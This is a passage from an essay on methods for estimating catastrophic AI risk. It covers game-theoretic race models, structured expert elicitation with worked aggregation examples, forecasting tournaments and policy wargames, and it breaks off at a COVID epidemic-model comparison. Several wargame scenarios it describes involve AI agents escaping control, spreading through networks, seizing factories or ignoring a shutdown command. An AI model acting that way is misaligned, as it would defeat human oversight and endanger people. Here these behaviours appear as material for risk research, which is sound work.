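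The reason is that, if θ is 1.5, the benefit of consuming C times the subsistence level is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), which can never exceed 2. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which provides 99.5% of the maximum benefit. Even unlimited wealth could add only half a percent, and few people would risk extinction for that. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 6%. The advice to accept almost no risk therefore depends on the assumed subsistence level as well as on θ.

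Both papers are about what a wise planner should do. Neither includes a laboratory or government that decides whether to build the AI. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a few political leaders or executives with little fear of existential risk may make that decision for everyone.

### What the models derive and what they assume

| Model | Follows from the actors' choices or aims | Entered by the modeller |
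|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How far teams cut safety | The link from safety level to disaster |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How long firms stay above the safety threshold | The disaster rate there; the speed of safety progress |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether states race or pause | The 15% risk from racing |
| Hudson | The AI's decision to kill | Its power and its aims |
| Jones | How much to spend | The risk, and how far money reduces it |
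| Growiec and Prettner | How a misaligned AI harms people; how much risk to accept | The chances of takeover and misalignment |

None of these models derives the catastrophe entirely from the actors' behaviour. The race models come closest to the original demand, since changing the rules changes the risk. But each of them also depends on a technical quantity, how dangerous a carelessly built AI is, and the modeller assumes its value. The economists have thus roughly reversed Martin's proposal, which was to use equations for the technical steps and judgement for the political ones.

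The equations in these models let a regulator try out a policy. In the 2013 model, merging five hostile teams into two cuts the risk from 60% to zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the example for Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a government could somehow make safety advance at 70% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% a year to 3% and 6%. Firms facing a risk of 4% could then sustain pacing, although racing would still be an equilibrium. The equations also show where people disagree. Someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma and someone who expects a moratorium may differ only over how much a government fears losing control.

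Nobody has measured these payoffs. In the five-team race, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 60% to 20%, and nobody can tell which level of enmity describes OpenAI and Google. Even when the payoffs are known, the theory often allows more than one outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which unsafe development can make a player lose its winnings. If each player must either always be safe or always be unsafe, both are unsafe in equilibrium when the maximum risk of this loss is below about 52%, and both are safe when it is above 92%. Between those values, either outcome can be stable.

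Real players also depart from equilibrium. In that paper's experiment, people turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in games of this type, where an unsafe round moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1. People varied more than the language models, which followed extreme policies. A mathematical model in which all firms follow the same strategy misses this variation, which matters when the least careful firm is likely to win. The evidence is limited because the setback in these games affects only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe would affect everybody.

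Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. That is plausible over years of commercial competition, but much less so in a week when a company finds that its system has escaped and two governments have to decide what to do, with little idea of each other's intentions and no earlier case to learn from. Models of states' decisions about nuclear weapons also have few actors, and wargames study such choices by having people make them. Incentive models are more useful for the years before a crisis, when competition determines how far the firms' AI development has outpaced their safety work by the time something goes wrong.

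## Using expert judgement for steps that have no equation

An incentive model can show how far a firm will cut back on safety in a race, but nobody has an equation for whether a government will halt deployment of an AI system after a serious incident. Modellers usually estimate the probability of such a step through expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' probability estimates. Without this structure, experts tend to be overconfident, stay close to the first figure they hear, and interpret the same question slightly differently.

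### From a vague step to a usable number

"A government halts deployment after a serious incident" is too vague to have a probability. One expert may picture a regulator suspending a single chatbot for a week, and another a national ban on every advanced system. The modeller has to define the event so that an outsider could later tell whether it happened. For example, the event could be that within 90 days of the incident, the United States federal government issues a binding order that stops the developer from offering the system to anyone for at least 30 days. A voluntary withdrawal by the company would not count.

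The condition needs the same care. Suppose the condition is that an AI system, acting without instructions, causes at least $10 billion of damage, and investigators publicly name the developer. If earlier steps in the pathway have made the system misaligned and good at hiding it, the experts need to know that, or they will imagine an ordinary product failure. They also need to know that the officials in the scenario are unaware of it.

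Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out the remaining steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Publications, experience and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well, so they advise recruiting a varied group of 10 to 20 people who understand the question, although a panel gains little beyond the first 6 to 12. For the halt, the panel should include people who have issued such orders or fought them, such as former regulators and company lawyers, because an AI researcher may know a lot about the accident but very little about what the White House would do the week after.

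Each expert first answers privately, giving the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people think of reasons for them before they settle on a number. For a quantity, such as the number of days until the order, there is a fourth question: how confident the expert is that the truth lies inside the range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to a common level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%. If an expert says 16 to 100 days, with a best guess of 40 and 60% confidence, the 80% range is:

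Lower end = 40 − (40 − 16) × 80/60 = 8 days

Upper end = 40 + (100 − 40) × 80/60 = 120 days

The experts then see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value very high or very low. They don't have to agree. Afterwards each gives a second estimate in private, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

In one exercise, experts estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish were on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One participant's first answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.5 or less. After a discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. The median would have been 0.5 or less even before the discussion, so the exercise is also an argument against using the mean in small groups.

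*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on questions about natural resources. Pooled estimates almost always outperformed individual ones, and discussion removed ambiguity from the wording. This is decent evidence for the method, but only on questions whose answers could be checked.

IDEA is a modified version of Delphi, an older method in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and revise over several rounds. The third common method, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

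| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Written feedback between rounds | A discussion between two private rounds | Not required |
| How the analyst combines answers | Usually the median | Usually the plain average | An average weighted by test scores |
| Main difficulty for a political step | People may drift towards the middle without a reason | A persuasive speaker may sway the group | Somebody has to find relevant test questions |

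In Cooke's method, experts give ranges for quantities that the analyst knows but they don't. Each expert gets a calibration score, which is high if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they said they would, and an information score, which is high if the ranges are narrow. The analyst multiplies the two scores, usually drops anyone whose calibration is very bad, and scales the remaining products into weights that add up to one.

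### Combining 5%, 20% and 60%

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, put the probability of the halt at 5%, 20% and 60%. On the test questions, A scores 0.40 for calibration and 1.5 for information, B scores 0.20 and 1.5, and C scores 0.05 and 2.0. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. C gave the narrowest ranges, but they missed the true answer too often.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), so the three answers become 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The analyst then takes the cube root of their product and converts the result back to a probability.

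| Rule | Calculation | Probability of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5% + 20% + 60%) / 3 | 28.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | ∛(0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5) = 0.270, and 0.270 / 1.270 | 21.3% |
| Performance weights | 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% | 15% |

If A and C had swapped test scores, the weighted answer would have been 42.5%.

None of these rules is correct in every case. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right about how governments behave and the analyst can't tell which. The geometric mean of odds is more natural if all three share the same view of how governments behave and read the evidence with some error. But it is very sensitive to answers near zero. If A had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would have dropped only to 26.7%, while the geometric mean of odds would have dropped to 6.7%. A modeller who uses it is trusting A to distinguish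 a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance, which hardly anyone can do for an event like this.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on which outcome of the step the pathway requires. If catastrophe requires that the government fail to halt deployment, the rules put the probability of that failure at 71.7%, 78.7% and 85%, and switching between them changes the final risk by less than a fifth. If a pathway required the government to halt deployment, the same switch could nearly double the final risk.

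The ranges need combining too. Suppose A's range was 1% to 15%, B's 10% to 40% and C's 30% to 80%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends, as most users of IDEA do, gives 14% to 45%. That range excludes the best guesses of both A and C, so it hides their disagreement. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison across 73 elicitation studies found this kind of averaging inferior to combining whole distributions, and they advise publishing the individual answers beside the average.

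Averaging experts' estimates separately for each step can also mislead. If one expert gives 10% for each of two successive steps and another gives 90% for each, averaging each step and then multiplying gives 25%, while multiplying each expert's own numbers and then averaging gives 41%. The second method keeps each expert's estimates together, and a Monte Carlo simulation can do the same by drawing every input in a run from one expert.

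### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to elicit probabilities of existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the first results in 2023. The 169 participants, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, forecast alone and then in teams. They earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

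The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about one-eighth as much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's view much in four months of discussion, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. In the starfish exercise, discussion helped because people had misunderstood the question or missed a fact, but here the two groups seem to have understood each other and still disagreed. None of them expected to be alive in 2100, when the forecasts could be checked.

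A smaller follow-up brought together 22 people from the two extremes. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This time the two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. This is more useful than averaging their estimates, because it gives both sides something to check.

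By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
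| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are only weak evidence that they are right about extinction. The four outcomes all depend on the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If we treat them as one and use the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, they favour the experts' view by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. Somebody who had trusted both groups equally would then raise the chance of extinction from 1.7% to 2.3%, assuming that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction.

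The tournament provides no sign that it does. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the resolved questions, partly because the experts on climate technology were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so weighting people by accuracy, as in Cooke's method, would not settle which of the two extinction estimates to use. Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, although the group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's.

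### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry and policy people, economists and superforecasters. In the April and May 2026 round, it asked them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

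In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

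A modeller who copies "2050" into the first step of a pathway makes an error, because the dates apply only in the 80% case. The chance of reaching the milestone is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Many pathways also don't need a system that is better than professionals at everything, so the date for this milestone may not be the one the modeller needs.

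Progress has again been faster than the panel forecast. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would have an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's software tasks, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. Over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, the superforecasters by more.

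*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A modeller who draws only from the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out around half of the uncertainty.

### Language models as estimators

A panel takes time that few experts have. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, used IDEA to estimate how AI helps cyberattackers. Each risk model needed up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and computer security, so the team also tried a simulated panel. They had a language model write profiles of security specialists, such as someone who leads mock attacks on large companies. A language model then answered as each of five specialists, and the team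 averaged the five estimates.

The estimates changed sensibly when the attacker became more capable or the defence stronger. Pairs of estimates based on two similar benchmarks never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. The simulated panel agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. But estimates can easily be consistent without being accurate, and the five specialists are one language model given five biographies, so the same training data underlies all their errors.

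Forecasting contests provide evidence about accuracy, and AI systems have improved quickly in them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus in September. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier, and the remaining gap was far from significant. Pooling all 274 bots did much worse than pooling the best ten, so adding estimators doesn't help if most of them are poor.

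There are reasons to doubt that AI systems have fully matched human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the questions for which the benchmark gives entrants the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none clearly beat it once he corrected for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore have done well by copying the market, but most steps in a pathway to catastrophe have no market price.

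The question about the halt is also conditional, a kind that AI systems handle less well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that staff at the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff thought the systems had improved since but still trailed the best superforecasters. When they told a system to assume that AI progress is fast, it raised all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

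Governments are more likely to halt deployment after a frightening incident, so catastrophe might be more common in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one, even if every halt reduces the danger. To estimate the effect of a halt, a modeller has to hold the severity of the incident fixed. Otherwise the estimates, whether they come from people or machines, could make a useful policy look harmful.

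For now, language models look useful for drafting questions, finding base rates and filling in inputs that hardly affect the result. When an input strongly affects the result, a modeller can reasonably ask a language model to look for flaws in the experts' reasoning. Replacing the experts would mean relying on the language model's conditional forecasts, and nobody has yet shown that language models make these well.

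### When an elicited number belongs to a model

The critic of MTAIR would not count a survey result like the 3% from the 2022 tournament as a model. The participants wrote long explanations, but the number alone doesn't show whether experts and superforecasters disagree about misalignment or about what governments would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* similarly requires a risk model to include both a causal scenario and an estimate.

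The estimate for the halt can pass this test. It has a defined event, a stated condition, and a place in the structure, but it also needs the experts' reasons in writing. With those reasons recorded, if C said 60% because an emergency law gives officials the power to act, and Congress repeals the law, the analyst knows which estimate to revisit.

Written reasons also allow outsiders to check the numbers. As a test, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve estimates with explanations, three of which they had falsified along with their explanations, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though a test with one reviewer and three errors is only anecdotal. He would have had much less to object to if he had seen only the numbers.

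An elicited input can respond to incentives to some extent if the modeller splits it by a condition, as with the early-warning branch. Suppose the experts say that a government would halt deployment with probability 50% if rival states had agreed to do the same, and 10% if they hadn't. The modeller could then calculate, without reconvening the panel, that a treaty raising the chance of such an agreement from 30% to 60% would raise the probability of a halt from 22% to 34%. The economist's complaint still applies to anything the questions left out. Adding conditions also quickly increases the number of estimates needed. Four yes-or-no conditions require 16, about as many as Hemming and colleagues recommend for a whole day.

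### How elicitation fails

Experts who rely on the same source look like a consensus. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten experts provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand provide only about as much as 1.7. A narrow spread of answers is a warning sign when the experts also give the same explanation and cite the same two or three reports. Asking them for their sources before the discussion reveals this overlap, because afterwards they will all have read each other's sources.

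By contrast, when a question bundles several events, estimates tend to start far apart and move closer once people explain what they had in mind. A halt requires officials to learn of the danger, have the legal power to act, decide to use it, and get the company to comply. Expert A, who said 5%, may have assumed that the courts would block the order, while Expert C may have counted any order as a halt. Averaging their estimates would then combine answers to two different questions.

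The wording of a question can also confuse an event with opinions about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel's first results in 2025. For one question, panellists predicted what the panel would later judge to have happened, but the report treated their answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute had to revise the report after critics noticed. Someone who is certain that 20% of a panel will call progress "rapid" has not given a 20% chance of rapid progress. For the 2026 question about general intelligence, panellists do give a probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree.

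The lack of a track record is harder to fix. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. An analyst could test experts on how quickly regulators grounded aircraft or withdrew drugs after accidents, but nobody knows whether skill at those questions carries over to AI. As a result, the weights depend on which test questions the analyst happened to pick. In the example, swapping two experts' scores moved the answer from 15% to 42.5%, so an analyst who can't defend the choice of test should probably report the equal-weight result as well.

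The choice of panel can determine the result. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become specialists in its dangers, and people who do well in forecasting tournaments have learned that dramatic changes seldom happen on schedule. Averaging the tournament's two medians puts the risk of extinction at 1.7% if experts get half the weight and 0.9% if they get a fifth. A modeller who publishes each group's result separately at least shows readers how much the estimate depends on who was on the panel.

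## Using wargames for decisions by governments and firms

An expert estimating the chance that a government would halt deployment has to imagine what several officials know and how they would react to one another. In a wargame, different people play those officials and make the decisions, and somebody then works out the consequences. Martin suggested using wargames, as well as asking experts, to estimate how likely the United States and China are to fight over Taiwan. Researchers have run dozens of games about such a war and dozens more about crises involving advanced AI.

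### How a game is built and run

The designer starts with a scenario, the situation when play begins. In a game about the halt, the scenario might be that hospitals in several states have lost power, the damage has passed $10 billion, and a leading company's AI system may be responsible. The designer then chooses the roles. One person might play the White House adviser who would draft the order, and another the company's chief executive, who could withdraw the system before any order arrives.

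Each player receives only the information that the person they play would have. The chief executive might read a message from an engineer who saw the system ignore a shutdown command, while the adviser reads an intelligence summary in which analysts blame a foreign state. The players make their moves, and the game's staff decide what follows, which wargamers call adjudication. The players get an update, often set some days later, and move again. In the debrief, they explain why they acted as they did and what they would have done with different information, which a modeller needs to know as much as the decisions themselves.

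Wargames differ a lot in how the results of players' moves are decided. In a seminar game, the players discuss the crisis and a facilitator or expert decides what happens next. This is cheap and lets players try anything, but another facilitator might decide differently. In a game with fixed rules, the designers write down in advance what happens when, for instance, missiles reach a fleet. They can then repeat the game with other players, or change one assumption and compare the results, but players can only do things the rules cover.

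*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) also distinguishes games by purpose. Educational games train the players, analytic games provide data about a specific problem, and experimental games test how people make decisions. In one set of experimental games, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg varied whether the other side shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft, to see how this affected the risk of escalation. Cancian and colleagues think problems arise when people design a game for one purpose and use it for another, for example by treating a training exercise as evidence about a future war.

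### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Their own game is analytic and has fixed rules. They developed it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, and ran it 24 times to study a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan in 2026.

They based some rules on history. For example, they estimated how many troops China could ship across the strait from the landings in Normandy, on Okinawa and in the Falklands. For modern missiles, which have less of a record, they combined estimated probabilities. A ship fires two interceptors at each incoming supersonic missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, so the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. They also allowed for launch failures, guidance errors, electronic defences and a small chance of a gross mistake by either side, and condensed all this into a table for a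 20-sided die:

| Roll | Result of a salvo of 25 missiles |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | No hits |
| 7–13 | One hit |
| 14–17 | Two hits |
| 18–19 | Three hits |
| 20 | The whole group of ships destroyed |

In their example, Chinese bombers fire four salvoes at three American warships. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which makes three hits, one on each ship, and puts all three out of action.

The players supply judgement that such tables lack. A computer following simple rules might keep sending aircraft against ships after the longest-range missiles have run out, and lose all the aircraft, whereas a sensible player would pick another target.

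The team first played a base scenario three times, using what it considered the most likely value for each assumption. In two of these runs, the Chinese troops ashore failed to take any major city and ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it, and their position was untenable by day 21. The team scored this run as a stalemate trending against China. China lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet in all three runs.

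The other 21 runs changed the assumptions. In one variation, the United States and Japan had built 400 more hardened aircraft shelters. In another, a long-range American missile was useless against ships. The team also doubted its own estimate that ship defences would let only 7.4% of supersonic missiles hit. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defended themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%, so one variation used 25%. A higher hit rate hurts China more because it has far more ships exposed. Weapons can fall short of expectations by an even larger margin. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that one American air-to-air missile would hit 71% of the time, but in combat it hit 9% of the time.

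In most scenarios, the defenders kept Taiwan autonomous, but American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Cancian and colleagues concluded that an invasion would probably fail if Taiwan resisted and the United States joined the fighting within days with its full capabilities, could use its bases in Japan, and had enough air-launched long-range anti-ship missiles.

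Repeating the game also kept the team from concluding, from one run, that the invasion was hopeless. In that run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's own coast while invading and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Other players chose strategies that worked much better for China.

### The chance of a war is left out

China invades in all 24 runs because Cancian and colleagues assumed that it would. They warn that modelling an invasion does not mean one is probable. Their results are about whether Taiwan stays autonomous if China invades, not how likely China is to invade. Martin had proposed using wargames to estimate that likelihood.

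Three of the four conditions for a successful defence are also political: Taiwan must decide to resist, the United States to fight, and Japan to allow the use of its bases. The team treated these decisions as assumptions and varied some of them, for example by having Taiwan fight alone in one scenario. The game's rules and the players' choices determined the course of the military campaign, for which at least some of the numbers come from physics and past wars. So the most rigorous kind of wargame is strongest on the military steps, which resemble technical ones more than the political decisions do.

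China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading. CSIS's *Lights Out?* reports 26 games about a blockade and concludes that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain and could lead to a large war. A modeller can use this to add a route to war that doesn't start with an order to invade, but still needs another source for the probability that China imposes a blockade.

### Games about advanced AI

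RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs seminar games in which officials and analysts face a crisis caused by advanced AI. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. Each game has two turns, takes two hours and needs no preparation. Between ten and sixteen players usually act as members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The designers write the events of both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn hardly affect the crisis in the second. The games therefore provide evidence about what people would want to do, but very little about whether their decisions would work.

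*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of these runs. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

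The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the incident. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. They doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of infected machines.

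The three-step pathway at the start treated failed containment as a single probability. These games suggest splitting that probability by what officials believe in the first days, because a government that wrongly blames China may lose the partner it needs most.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario, which produced a similar result about beliefs. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures, while those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.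 Game-theoretic models of states usually fix in advance how much a government fears losing the race and losing control. Players in these games disagreed about how much to fear each, despite having the same briefing, so a modeller could add a branch for whose view prevails.

RAND has since extended its exercises from the White House to European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. The American series mainly produces proposals for government. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists early-warning systems for biological threats among the capabilities the United States could develop.

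In the RAND scenarios set in the White House, firms appear only in the briefings. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, players act for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as well as for the United States and China. Players can then discover that a government's plan depends on a company that has reasons not to cooperate.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page advertises a tabletop exercise that anyone can ask to run. One participant plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a distribution that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. This is close to the division Martin wanted, because a random draw settles the technical step and people make the political decisions. In one game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was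 the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. China may have had less leverage, in which case a model should include which government becomes alarmed. But these are only two games, so the difference could also come from the players or from the goals the AI player drew.

### Counting outcomes

Two of the three base runs of the Taiwan game ended in a decisive Chinese defeat. That rate of 67% is nearly useless even as an estimate of how the same game would turn out with similar players, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%. Even if all four groups in the Robot Insurgency runs had chosen the same response, up to 53% of similar groups might still have chosen differently. The four groups were also not very similar. One had eleven analysts and one current or former official, and another had eleven current or former officials and no analysts. The RAND team also made small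 changes to the scenario between runs.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but they would not show how real leaders would behave. Even a thousand games would only give a precise estimate of what invited players do for two hours in a situation designed to be worth discussing. A real president may have slept badly for a week, faces an election and makes decisions that could kill people. An American who plays a Chinese leader relies on an American's idea of how that leader thinks. The designers also choose which crises the players face. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because the danger might be very large, although they say it is unclear how it would arise. Cancian and colleagues present their results as plausible outcomes, not predictions.

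Language models could make it practical to run a thousand games. For *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University had an AI play Russia against NATO defence attachés in a game about the Arctic. The organisers had no Russian officials to compare it with, so they asked the attachés, and Russia specialists who had not played, whether its behaviour was plausible. These evaluators agreed with one another only in some areas. Confidence in the AI player therefore depends on expert judgement, which a modeller might have hoped the game would replace.

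Language models also varied less than people in the much simpler race game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. If that holds in a crisis too, simulated players won't make some of the odd decisions that people make. Repeating the game with the same language model would not help, because its errors would recur.

### From a game to a branch in the model

A modeller can still use the games by separating the choices from their frequencies. One workable procedure has five steps.

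1. Before the game, the modeller writes down the branches that the model already has for the step.
2. Several groups with different backgrounds play. Note-takers record each decision, what the players knew at the time and the reasons they gave.
3. The modeller adds a branch for every new choice that would change a later step and that specialists consider feasible, even if only one group made it.
4. A separate panel, whose members neither designed nor played the game, estimates the probability of each branch through structured elicitation. The panel sees the players' reasons but not how many groups made each choice. If its members hear that three groups out of four ordered a halt, they are likely to start from 75%.
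5. The modeller runs a sensitivity analysis and designs the next game around the branches that affect the result most.

The halt is an example of what this can change. In the elicitation example, the experts had to assume that investigators had publicly named the developer. The players in the Robot Insurgency games did not have that information when they first had to respond, so the modeller drops the assumption and asks the new panel about three cases. The numbers are again invented.

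| What officials believe in the first week | Probability of this belief | Probability of a halt, given this belief |
|---|---|---|
| The company's AI system acted on its own | 40% | 50% |
| A foreign state attacked | 35% | 5% |
| They don't know | 25% | 15% |

P(halt) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 26%

A panel that considered only the first case would have put the probability of a halt at 50%, about twice the estimate across all three cases. The branches also let the modeller evaluate policies. If better forensic work raised the chance of a correct attribution from 40% to 70%, and the other two cases shrank in proportion, the probability of a halt would rise to 38%.

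A game might also expose a gap in how the modeller defined the event. Suppose one chief executive withdraws the system on the second day to avoid blame. That doesn't count as a halt under the definition, but it might contain the system just as well. The modeller then needs to add a separate branch for voluntary withdrawal, or the model will overstate the risk.

If the final result depends heavily on the 5% in the second row, the modeller can borrow Lin-Greenberg's method. Half of the groups, chosen at random, receive an intelligence report that blames a foreign state, and the other half receive one that blames the AI system. The difference between the two halves' rates of ordering a halt is better evidence than either rate alone. Neither rate is a good estimate of what a real government would do, because players may be too bold or too relaxed about the stakes, but that bias would be present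 in both halves. The panel can use the difference to check whether its 5% and 50% are too far apart.

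## The COVID comparison

Martin and Cowen both appealed to the COVID models. Martin described them as equations with sociological judgement around them, and Cowen as models that data can test. Anyone can check both descriptions, because the equations are public and other researchers have scored thousands of the forecasts.

### The equations

In an SEIR model, s, e, i and r are the shares of the population that are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead. The equations give the daily change in each share:

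Susceptible: ds/dt = −βsi

Exposed: de/dt = βsi − σe

Infectious: di/dt = σe − γi

Recovered: dr/dt = γi

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. New infections are proportional to s times i, because each one requires a susceptible person to meet an infectious person. The average person spends 1/σ days exposed and 1/γ days infectious.

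The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the number of people one case infects at the start. If β is 0.5 a day and the infectious period, 1/γ, is five days, R₀ is 2.5. As people recover and become immune, the number falls to R = R₀ × s, where s is the share of people still susceptible. R reaches 1 when s is 40%, so the herd-immunity threshold is 1 − 1/2.5 = 60%.

The epidemic doesn't stop there. At the moment it crosses the threshold, about 23% of the population is carrying the virus, and those people go on to infect others, though fewer than one each. The share z that eventually catches it satisfies:

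z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

For an R₀ of 2.5 this gives 89%. If 1% of infections are fatal, 8,900 people in every million die.

### Letting contacts fall as deaths rise

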